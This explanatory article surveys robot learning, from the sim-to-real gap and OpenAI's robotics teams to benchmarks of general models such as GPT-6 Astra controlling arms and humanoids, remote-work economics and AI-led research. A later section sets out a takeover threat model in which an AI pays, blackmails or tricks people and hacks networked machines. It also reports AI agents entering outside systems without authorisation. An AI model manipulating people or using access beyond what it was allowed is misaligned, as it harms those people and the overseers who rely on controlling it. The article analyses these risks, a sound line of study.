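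### From simulation to reality

If real practice is so expensive, the obvious answer is to practise in simulation. The difficulty is that a controller can do well there and fail on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated world and the real one the reality gap. They use "performance gap" for its effect on a particular controller, written π:

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

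Here J is the controller's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In the simplest case, where each attempt earns one point for success and nothing for failure, J is the success rate. A controller that succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones then has a performance gap of 0.35.

The errors have many sources. Simulators usually treat objects and robot parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend. They also simplify contact. Two surfaces may touch at only a few points in a simulator, while real materials deform and can stick, slip or separate. Few simulators model the battery, so a controller may call for more force than the motors can deliver when the voltage drops. Training by trial and error can add to the problem, because it rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, even if it depends on a mistake in the physics.

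Goldberg says that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, and even for backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for manipulating objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A walking robot probably has more room for error. If its foot lands slightly off target, the ground still holds it up and it can correct its balance with the next step.

Engineers can work around an imperfect simulator by training the controller in many slightly different simulations, varying the friction, weights and lighting, until it copes with almost any combination. The real world is then just one more variation. This technique is called domain randomisation, and OpenAI's robot hand was one of its most ambitious tests.

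### What OpenAI learned from its robot hand

OpenAI wanted to build robots from the start. Its 2016 research plan included a robot for basic housework, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, a history of the team for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. In May 2017, OpenAI began work on getting a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The team had solved the cube in simulation by July, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019). A year later, the physical hand could still only turn a block, and OpenAI did not announce that it had solved the cube until October 2019.

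A standard algorithm chose the moves to solve the puzzle, while the neural networks had to track the cube and carry out the moves without dropping it. The machine illustrates Moravec's observation, because existing software handled the part that people find clever.

The team automated domain randomisation to get from simulation to the real hand. Training began in one fixed simulation. Whenever the network performed well enough, the program widened the range of conditions, such as the size and mass of the cube or the friction of the fingers. On the earlier task of turning a block, this eventually doubled the real hand's success compared with manually set ranges. The hand also coped with disturbances that were not part of its training, including prods from a stuffed giraffe.

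OpenAI's robotic hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the maximum. The hand learned this delicate task with no real-world training, which is a fair point in favour of simulation. But learning to handle that single object took 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

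OpenAI then gave up on robots for a while, winding down its robotics team in 2020 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). Many accounts date the closure to 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it on the Gradient Dissent podcast, in the episode *What could make AI conscious?* He said the main obstacle was data. The team had expected to go far with trial and error on data it generated itself. By 2021 he believed that pretraining, as in language models, could produce intelligence at about a hundredth of the cost, but robotics had no comparable body of data.

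Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company would probably have carried on. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the method had failed, and much better evidence that a company pursuing AGI could achieve more by putting the same money and people into text.

He also described two ways to return to robotics. One was to hire people to operate robots, record a million examples and train a model on them. The other was to wait for powerful video models. He thought these would make manipulation much easier to learn, but they would need far more computing power than text models and might be too large to control a robot in real time.

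OpenAI later tried both. It began hiring for a new robotics team in 2024, after its startup fund had invested in several robot companies, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024). It also worked with one of those companies, Figure, until Figure decided in February 2025 to develop its own AI. Dir.bg's *OpenAI тихо влезе в роботиката* describes a laboratory that OpenAI opened in San Francisco that same month. Its staff grew to about a hundred, with operators working in three shifts to steer robot arms that put bread in toasters and folded clothes. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that the robotics team announced in 2026 by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, grew out of the company's research on simulating the world. That research programme had also absorbed the team behind the video generator Sora.

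In November 2026, less than six months after that announcement, OpenAI dissolved the stand-alone team, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its product organisation. The company told Shao that it had started the year expecting robotics to build on video models like Sora, but had since found that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be used directly to control robots. It still plans to build a humanoid, and Altman expects a demonstration in 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*.

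Money may have played a part, since Shao also reports heavy losses and pressure to drop side projects. But if OpenAI's technical explanation is right, it weakens the reason for the first closure, which was that robots lacked data of their own in 2020. The company now believes that training on other kinds of data can make up for much of that shortage. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, thinks specialist firms still have an advantage. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), he argues that their robots already work in places like factories and collect data there that the AI laboratories don't have.

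## How well do robots work now, and can a general-purpose model run one?

OpenAI now expects its general-purpose models to run robots, a job for which robotics companies have built dedicated models. The best dedicated models are robot foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks.

### From a camera image to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. If a vision-language-action model controls the arm, this happens:

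1. The cameras take a picture. Software cuts it into small patches and turns each patch, and each word of the instruction, into a list of numbers.
2. A neural network that has already trained on images and text from the web processes all the lists together. Because of that earlier training, it can pick out the cup and the shelf.
3. The network outputs a movement: how far the gripper should travel in each direction, how it should turn, and whether it should open or close.
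4. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take another picture, and the cycle starts again.

Web data contains hardly any motor commands, so developers train the network further on recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, a newsletter article from October 2026, traces the design to Google's RT-2 from 2023. To build RT-2, Google's researchers took a model that could process text and images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

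Models like RT-2 output movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. A simple scheme divides the distance a gripper can travel in one step, say 25.6 centimetres, into 256 one-millimetre slots and gives each slot its own token. Developers can then use a language model almost unchanged. But the largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. It produced only one to three commands a second, so a cup that slips may hit the floor before the next command arrives.

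Tokens also make motion less smooth, because the model rounds each movement to the nearest slot. Many later models instead generate a whole stretch of movement at once, as continuous values. In one common method, the network starts from random numbers and adjusts them all over several rounds until they resemble the movements in the training data. π0, the first such model from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, so the arm can keep moving while the network computes the next second.

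π0 is fast partly because it is small, with 3.3 billion weights. The largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion, according to Understanding Robots, while estimates for GPT-6 Astra run to trillions. The small models produce plausible movements but are worse at long plans and unfamiliar settings.

One way to get both knowledge and speed is to put a slow planner above a fast controller. Google tried this in 2022 with SayCan, in which a language model broke "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and other software moved the robot. NVIDIA's research digest *R²D²* describes a newer system of this kind, ThinkAct. Its planner compresses the plan into a short list of numbers that guides a separate action model. During training, the planner is rewarded for plans that reach the goal by a physically realistic path.

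The newest design builds on video prediction. A world model predicts how a scene will change, and a world action model predicts the coming video and the robot's actions together. A network trained on many videos of towels can predict that a lifted corner will hang down, so it mainly has to learn which motor commands lift the corner. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* claims that such models can help robots do tasks missing from their robot training data, such as ironing or untying shoelaces. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*, one part of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 analyses the scene and another can generate either video or joint angles and gripper positions for a robot.

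### Fourteen tasks, five grades

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show how often it fails, or whether it could fold a different shirt. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for evidence on both questions. They chose fourteen concrete tasks and graded the best robot for each, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that work without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow a script.

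| Grade in February 2026 | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
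| Pilot deployment | Robots do it for real, in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and have proved their value | Pick warehouse items of varying fragility; manoeuvre underwater |

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed warehouse arm, stows and retrieves items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such systems above 99%. But Vulcan works in a zone that people don't enter, moves only within a narrow range, and calls for a person when it can't handle something. Robots are much worse at assembling furniture. The best one, at Berkeley, could position only one type of plank. A person drove the screws, and the last plank had special handles.

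Tasks that mainly involve moving about sit higher on the scale than most manipulation, which leaves less room for error.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument is much stronger for the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot that is three times slower does as much as a person does in six hours and forty minutes, while one that is ten times slower does only two hours' worth. Slowness may not matter in a home, where nobody has to wait beside the robot while it does the laundry.

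They identify the main bottleneck as transfer, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door and a lockbox with a key. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. A robot that can open only one door has few uses, but one that can only pick items can still be useful in a warehouse, because the operator can arrange the work around it.

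Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions. Physical Intelligence says that one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and that another, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in other homes. Even for these tasks, nobody had tested how the robots handle objects in different conditions, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried-on food.

A robot doing a long household job also has to be very reliable at each step. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the whole job about 60% of the time.

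Foundation models had become the standard approach to harder tasks, but developers still had to train them further on each task. Commercial robots mostly did simpler jobs, which purpose-built systems already handled well.

### Robots at work, and at the races

Several companies claim results that go beyond a demonstration. DYNA Robotics reports that its machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. Towels are all alike and among the easiest things to fold. The battery maker CATL says that its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. That is impressive if accurate, because the attached cables twist and sag. The company Figure released an uncut, hour-long video of its humanoid sorting packages. It claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot was about four times slower than an average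 worker.

Humanoid robots also do paid work. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes under a contract with the logistics company GXO, according to the *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* from New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market research.

Homes are much harder for robots, which still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites this figure from Stanford's AI Index.

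Success at one physical task is weak evidence of success at another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres faster than the human world record. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that the sprinters stopped by running into a barrier, and that one caught fire.

It also reports that the leading American robot models have had almost no independent testing. Their makers release videos and blog posts, and most of the American models on public leaderboards come from organisations with a reason to publish them, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. Testing also takes a lot of time and equipment. The startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots.

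### GR00T 2 and learning from one demonstration

Several companies have worked on the transfer problem since February 2026. In August the startups Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could do a task after a single human demonstration. When told to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, Generalist's model removed the paper first, without any instruction to do so.

NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a world action model, in November. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that the model averaged 71% success over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five.

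Without any demonstration, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, according to the announcement. Its average success rate can't be worked out from this count. The average would be 8% if the model had tried every task ten times and succeeded once at each of those 40, but close to 80% if it nearly always succeeded at them. The count therefore can't be compared with the 71% and the 95%, or used to work out how much the first demonstration added.

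The training data included 100,000 hours (11.4 years) of first-person video of people doing things with their hands. That is a very large amount for robotics, but tiny compared with the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap. An earlier version, GR00T N1.7, used 20,854 hours (2.4 years) of such video. NVIDIA contrasts this with the few thousand hours of teleoperation (3,000 hours would be about four months) used for the version before that.

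Teleoperation is evidently no longer the only way to add training data. People can record it with head-mounted cameras while they do their ordinary work, without a robot present. NVIDIA says GR00T 2 can learn a skill from human demonstrations and transfer it to different robot bodies without any robot demonstrations.

Some earlier evidence suggests that training on videos of people helps. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* reports that a previous model handled new objects successfully 15% of the time, and 55% of the time after further training on videos that included those objects. The later results may not be comparable because the tests differ.

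These figures all come from NVIDIA, and the significance of the 95% depends on which 50 tasks it picked. Five demonstrations would be remarkably few if the tasks called for movements the model had never produced, but if they were close to the training data, a demonstration may do little more than indicate which known skill to use. Customers' use of the model is also at an early stage. Nexuni is testing it on laundry, Siemens is evaluating it, and Foxconn is applying it to server assembly.

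### A general model takes the controls

GR00T 2 is still a model built for robots, so models built for other work make it easier to judge whether general intelligence carries over to controlling a body.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models can run robots at Anthropic in July, in *Claude plays robotics*. They connected the models to several simulated robots and a real four-legged one, and varied how much of the control the model handled itself. At the lowest level, the model set the force of each motor. It could also write a program to do this, or give instructions to a controller that somebody else had already trained.

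How a general model was connected to the robot mattered as much as which model was used. When general models controlled a simulated arm directly in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, they succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. They did far better when they directed a vision-language-action model that produced the movements, but the pair still did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Earlier general models lost most of that smaller model's ability, while the best recent ones preserved most of it and helped on tasks it couldn't do by itself.

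Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model computed its next command. A real robot would have fallen over in that time, because controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds.

GPT-6 Astra did much better two months later. Understanding Robots reports that in one test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, where a robot arm has to place a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Astra could specify exact gripper positions itself, which earlier general models had mostly been unable to do usefully.

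NVIDIA then tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, without training it further on robot data. It ran Astra both as an agent, working inside a continuing session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and in a simpler set-up that NVIDIA calls a direct policy. The table gives the results from unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

| System | Success rate | Time or cost |
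|---|---|---|
| Astra as an agent | 74.8% | About $36.40 for each success |
| Astra as a direct policy | 66.3% | About $1.96 for each success, and 18.56 seconds for each decision |
| Best dedicated model on the leaderboard | 51.0% | Not given |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a dedicated model | 36.8% | Milliseconds for each decision |
| π0.5, a dedicated model | 28.0% | Milliseconds for each decision |

The 51.0% comes from the public leaderboard, not NVIDIA's own runs, so the comparison with Astra is less exact than the one with the two models below it. Even so, a general model beat the specialist models at the kind of task they were built for, though it was extremely slow. The direct version would take over six minutes on a job that needs twenty decisions.

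NVIDIA says that models rank in about the same order on RoboLab as in a benchmark with real robots. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed with a real arm, where a cup keeps sliding while the model computes.

*RoboDojo* (2026), another set of tests with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, gives a better idea of where Astra's advantage comes from. Astra briefly ranked first on the simulated tasks, but Understanding Robots found that its results were very uneven. It excelled at tasks that need only simple handling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and did poorly at those that need precision. The best dedicated models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have put one of them first.

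The same split appeared when general models ran a humanoid. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write and run code for a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering through a warehouse. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks and could play a toy piano. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

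Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model managed to put a box on a shelf, it did so by having the robot press the box between its palms without closing its fingers. This resembles the earlier hypothetical AI that can explain where every plate goes but then drops it, although the difficulty may also arise because a simulated hand is harder to use than a real one.

### PhAIL: a real arm and a real job

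Simulations can make a slow model look better than it is, and they can simulate physical contact inaccurately. The most direct test is therefore PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, which uses a real robot arm and a task that warehouses pay people to do. Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026) launched it in March. Positronic sells help connecting AI to robots, so it has a commercial interest in the field, though not obviously in any one model.

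The task is order picking. An operator puts items into one container, and a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move them one at a time into another. The human baseline is a person teleoperating the same arm.

Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. Successes per minute also accounts for speed, but fast failures don't raise it. Figures attributed to the leaderboard for November 2026 give human teleoperation 94.7% reliability and 1.83 successes per minute, and GPT-6 Astra 64.1% and 0.45. These figures are provisional, but if they hold, Astra takes about two minutes and 13 seconds per success, about four times as long as the human operator's 33 seconds.

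A reliability of 64.1% would be a striking result for a model that OpenAI didn't build to control robots. It suggests that much of what Astra learned elsewhere is useful for guiding an arm. But a warehouse would have to send someone to deal with more than one attempt in three, and most of the remaining gap can't be due to the arm, given how well a person can operate it.

The score also reflects both Astra and the software that connected it to the arm. Robocurve showed how much that software can matter when it had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost $164.34 in computing per attempt. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another answer, it succeeded in all ten, and the time fell to 4 minutes and the cost to $12.72.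 Ten attempts is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a fourfold gain in speed. A general model's low score may therefore reflect its connection to the robot as much as its intelligence.

The November figures are not directly comparable with the spring ones. In the spring, Positronic tested four vision-language-action models, and the best reached 5% of human throughput, according to Positronic Robotics' *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?* That test measured units per hour and mean time between failures, as Robotics & Automation News reported at the time. Astra's 25%, eight months later, is five times as high, but the two percentages may use different human baselines. Someone who picks items by hand is much faster than someone who steers an arm from a console, so the choice of baseline alone could account for a good part of the difference.

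### Who should control the motors?

Roboticists disagree about what Astra's results mean for dedicated models. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might well end up handling both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Infobae, still sees a place for small models that run on the robot's own computer, because a robot that depends on a remote server needs a constant connection.

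The delay is partly an engineering problem, since Robocurve's new controls removed much of it without a new model. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of a legged robot would need responses about a hundred times faster. An arm bolted to a table can stay still until the model responds, so general-purpose models are more likely to be used first in slow laboratory work or light manufacturing than in humanoids.

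For now, the evidence favours using general models to work out what to do and notice when something has gone wrong, and small models to control fast, precise movement, which they do better. A general model that can call on a small one for movement can already run a robot through simple jobs. Without one, it can do some of the same jobs, but too slowly and expensively for most customers.

### Does dexterity need touch?

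A lack of touch data may be a deeper cause of robots' weak grasping than delay. In May 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* how robotics companies pay people to carry out manual tasks and record them, partly on video. In an essay that September, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objected that dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record.

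Touch might matter for tasks such as holding a wet glass. When the glass starts to slip, a person feels it in the fingertips and grips harder before the slip is visible. On video, the fingers hide the point of contact, and a firm grip can look just like a loose one. A model can learn from the video where the hand goes, but it can only estimate how hard the hand presses.

The creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges for robots, chose tasks that he thought would defeat machines with cameras and simple grippers. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" them. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter without force sensors. He attributed their success to having enough demonstrations to make up for the missing sensors.

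This shows that some delicate tasks don't require touch, but not that video of people is enough, because the demonstrations were teleoperated and so included the robot's own motor commands. The robot also wasn't very dexterous. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's success rate across the Olympic tasks averaged around 52%, and with the key, the robot was about five times slower than a person.

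NVIDIA's recordings of people include hand tracking and footage from wrist cameras, and the company has released a model that reconstructs hand movement in three dimensions. If the model is accurate enough, it resolves one of Goldberg's doubts about training on human video, that nobody could recover the exact positions of the fingers. The recordings still don't measure force, so a robot would have to learn how much to use from its own practice or in simulation. NVIDIA now offers a simulator that models how a strawberry gives way when gripped.

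Teleoperation provides another argument against Brooks. If an operator can reach 94.7% on PhAIL by watching the arm, without feeling what it holds, then order picking doesn't require touch at the moment of action. Brooks could fairly answer that the operator knows from a lifetime of handling things roughly how heavy a bottle is and how easily a carton dents, and that the model may lack this experience.

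Adding a sensor is not enough either. In Anthropic's test with the simulated arm, the general models received readings from force sensors in the gripper and still failed at least 94% of the time. In a separate experiment with the simulated humanoid, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, but seven of them could not turn that information into a suitable grip and broke the dish at least once.

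The data Brooks says is missing can be collected. His May essay mentions that some operators wear gloves that record their finger movements and sometimes the forces too. But gloves cost more than a camera, and the decades of cooking videos on YouTube were filmed without them.

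## What can an AI do in the world without a body?

Clumsy robot hands limit an AI only in manual work. People who expect AI to have large effects, good or bad, think software can achieve a great deal before robots improve. Much paid work and most AI research already happen on computers, and an AI may be able to get people or networked machines to do much of the rest.

### How much work can people do from home?

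The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done remotely comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman ruled out US occupations that tie people to a place, such as those where most workers are outdoors every day. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs tend to pay better, so they account for 46% of wages. The share of such jobs was lower in poorer countries.

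Dingel and Neiman regard the 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* Remote work came fairly close to that level during the pandemic. In October 2020, 31.6% of Americans who had kept their jobs were always working from home, according to *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025).

An AI could also take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest. Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o judge which tasks in a US government database of occupations a person could do remotely, and it classified 34% of them as remote. But all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, so an AI without a body could do part of many jobs but all of relatively few. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that 40% of US labour income is potentially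 exposed to automation by generative AI.

All these figures are below half, so a system that did every remote job and nothing else would narrowly miss OpenAI's definition of AGI, at least if value is measured by wages. That definition requires a system to do most economically valuable work.

How much the economy would grow if AI did all the remote work depends on how well remote work can replace physical work. If a building firm gets unlimited free architects but no more bricklayers, it will soon have more designs than it can build. Epoch AI uses a standard formula for this:

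$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Y is output, A is the level of technology, R is the amount of remote work, and N is the amount of other work. α is the share of work that is remote, here 0.34. The important number is σ, which is high if one kind of work can easily replace the other.

In the pessimistic case, σ is 0.5 and ρ is therefore −1. Economists use the same σ for food and other goods, since no number of refrigerators will feed a starving person. Suppose A, R and N all start at 1. If AI makes R practically unlimited, the remote term disappears and output rises to N/0.66, or about 1.5 times N. Epoch AI also assumes that half the displaced remote workers move to physical jobs. This raises the number of physical workers from 66 to 83 in every 100, so N grows by about a quarter and output levels off at about 1.9 times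 its starting value, however many digital workers are added.

In the optimistic case σ is 10, and output grows more than tenfold if remote work increases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Epoch AI's analyst considers this more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% when around a third of workers went home in 2020. That is weak evidence for a high σ, because accountants kept doing accounts at home, while nurses, drivers and electricians kept going to work. The lockdowns therefore provide little evidence on whether more desk work can replace physical work such as bricklaying. Dingel and Neiman themselves warned, in an article for the research network CEPR, that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably depend on each other in important ways.

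The other evidence comes from studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which mostly put σ between 1 and 3. Any value above 1 removes the ceiling in this model. But skilled work includes surgery and electrical work as well as desk work, so a value below 1 remains a serious possibility. Even with the ceiling, the change to an economy would be very large.

### AI research as desk work

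AI researchers spend their days reading papers, writing code, starting training runs and studying the results. An AI that does these things well can speed up its successor's development without needing a body. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

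In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, which means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but didn't reach AL5 in any area.

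Anthropic calculated the 26% figure from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and has a commercial interest in the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate work that AI produced.

The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds the work up. In an August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason may be that people still check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and human review, the remaining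 tenth, took as long as before, the project could go at most ten times faster. If review made up half the project, it could go at most twice as fast.

### Paying, persuading and breaking in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. With internet access, it could also do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, including taking over robots.

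Software can already get people to act. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back. A language model also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But neither result was the system's goal, so these examples are weak evidence that an AI could steer people towards a goal for months while some of them grew suspicious.

An AI may not need to do much persuading to hire people. If it had money, it could place an order with a courier, a machine shop or a laboratory like any other customer. It also doesn't always need permission to get into networked machines. In 2026 AI agents got into real outside systems without authorisation, including those of the startup Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

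The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Each participant chatted by text with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a UK policy issue, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

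AI changed people's attitudes more than any human group it competed against did. It beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI led largely because it made more arguments. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only matched debaters who had been practising against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

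The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

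The AI's advantage of about 15 pence in the pound is large for a ten-minute chat. But the participants had taken a paid survey and agreed to talk, whereas a street canvasser first has to get people to stop. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. In the attitude experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

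It might not matter that the effect fades if an AI needed someone to do only a single job, since it could ask straight away. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is much less serious than risking a career or breaking the law, and the experiments don't show how persuasive AI would be in those cases.

### Who keeps the computers running?

Data centres need people to keep them running. Technicians replace failed parts, line crews repair the power supply after storms, and factory workers make the next generation of chips with materials that others have mined and shipped. Software that did away with these people would eventually stop running. Until there are enough capable robots to do this work, a software-only system depends on human industry, whatever its goals are.

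An AI's dependence on human workers gives people less control over it than it might seem to. The crew that repairs a power line usually doesn't know which programs the line supports, and cutting off a region's electricity to stop one AI would also cut off its hospitals. An AI could also keep paying people for the work. So this dependence gives a hostile AI a strong reason not to kill everyone early on, but it is a much weaker obstacle to the AI gaining influence.

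The supply of electricity and chips also limits an AI with good intentions. A better program can be copied to thousands of machines in minutes, but only if those machines already exist. Research outside computing also has to wait for physical processes, as Amodei concedes. A medical trial that has to follow patients for two years will take at least two years, however well it is designed. An AI could run many trials at once, choose better ones or replace some with simulations, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

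### 153 novices in a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", rather than robots. How useful these assistants would be depends partly on how far instructions can replace practical experience.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the laboratory process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

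Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The groups differed by only one person, so the result doesn't suggest that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The results suggested a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could still explain the gap. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from success being about a quarter less likely to its being more than two and a half times as likely.

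The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' experience suggests why the advice didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that are hard for a beginner to notice. Some of these failures were therefore due to the models' knowledge rather than their lack of a body.

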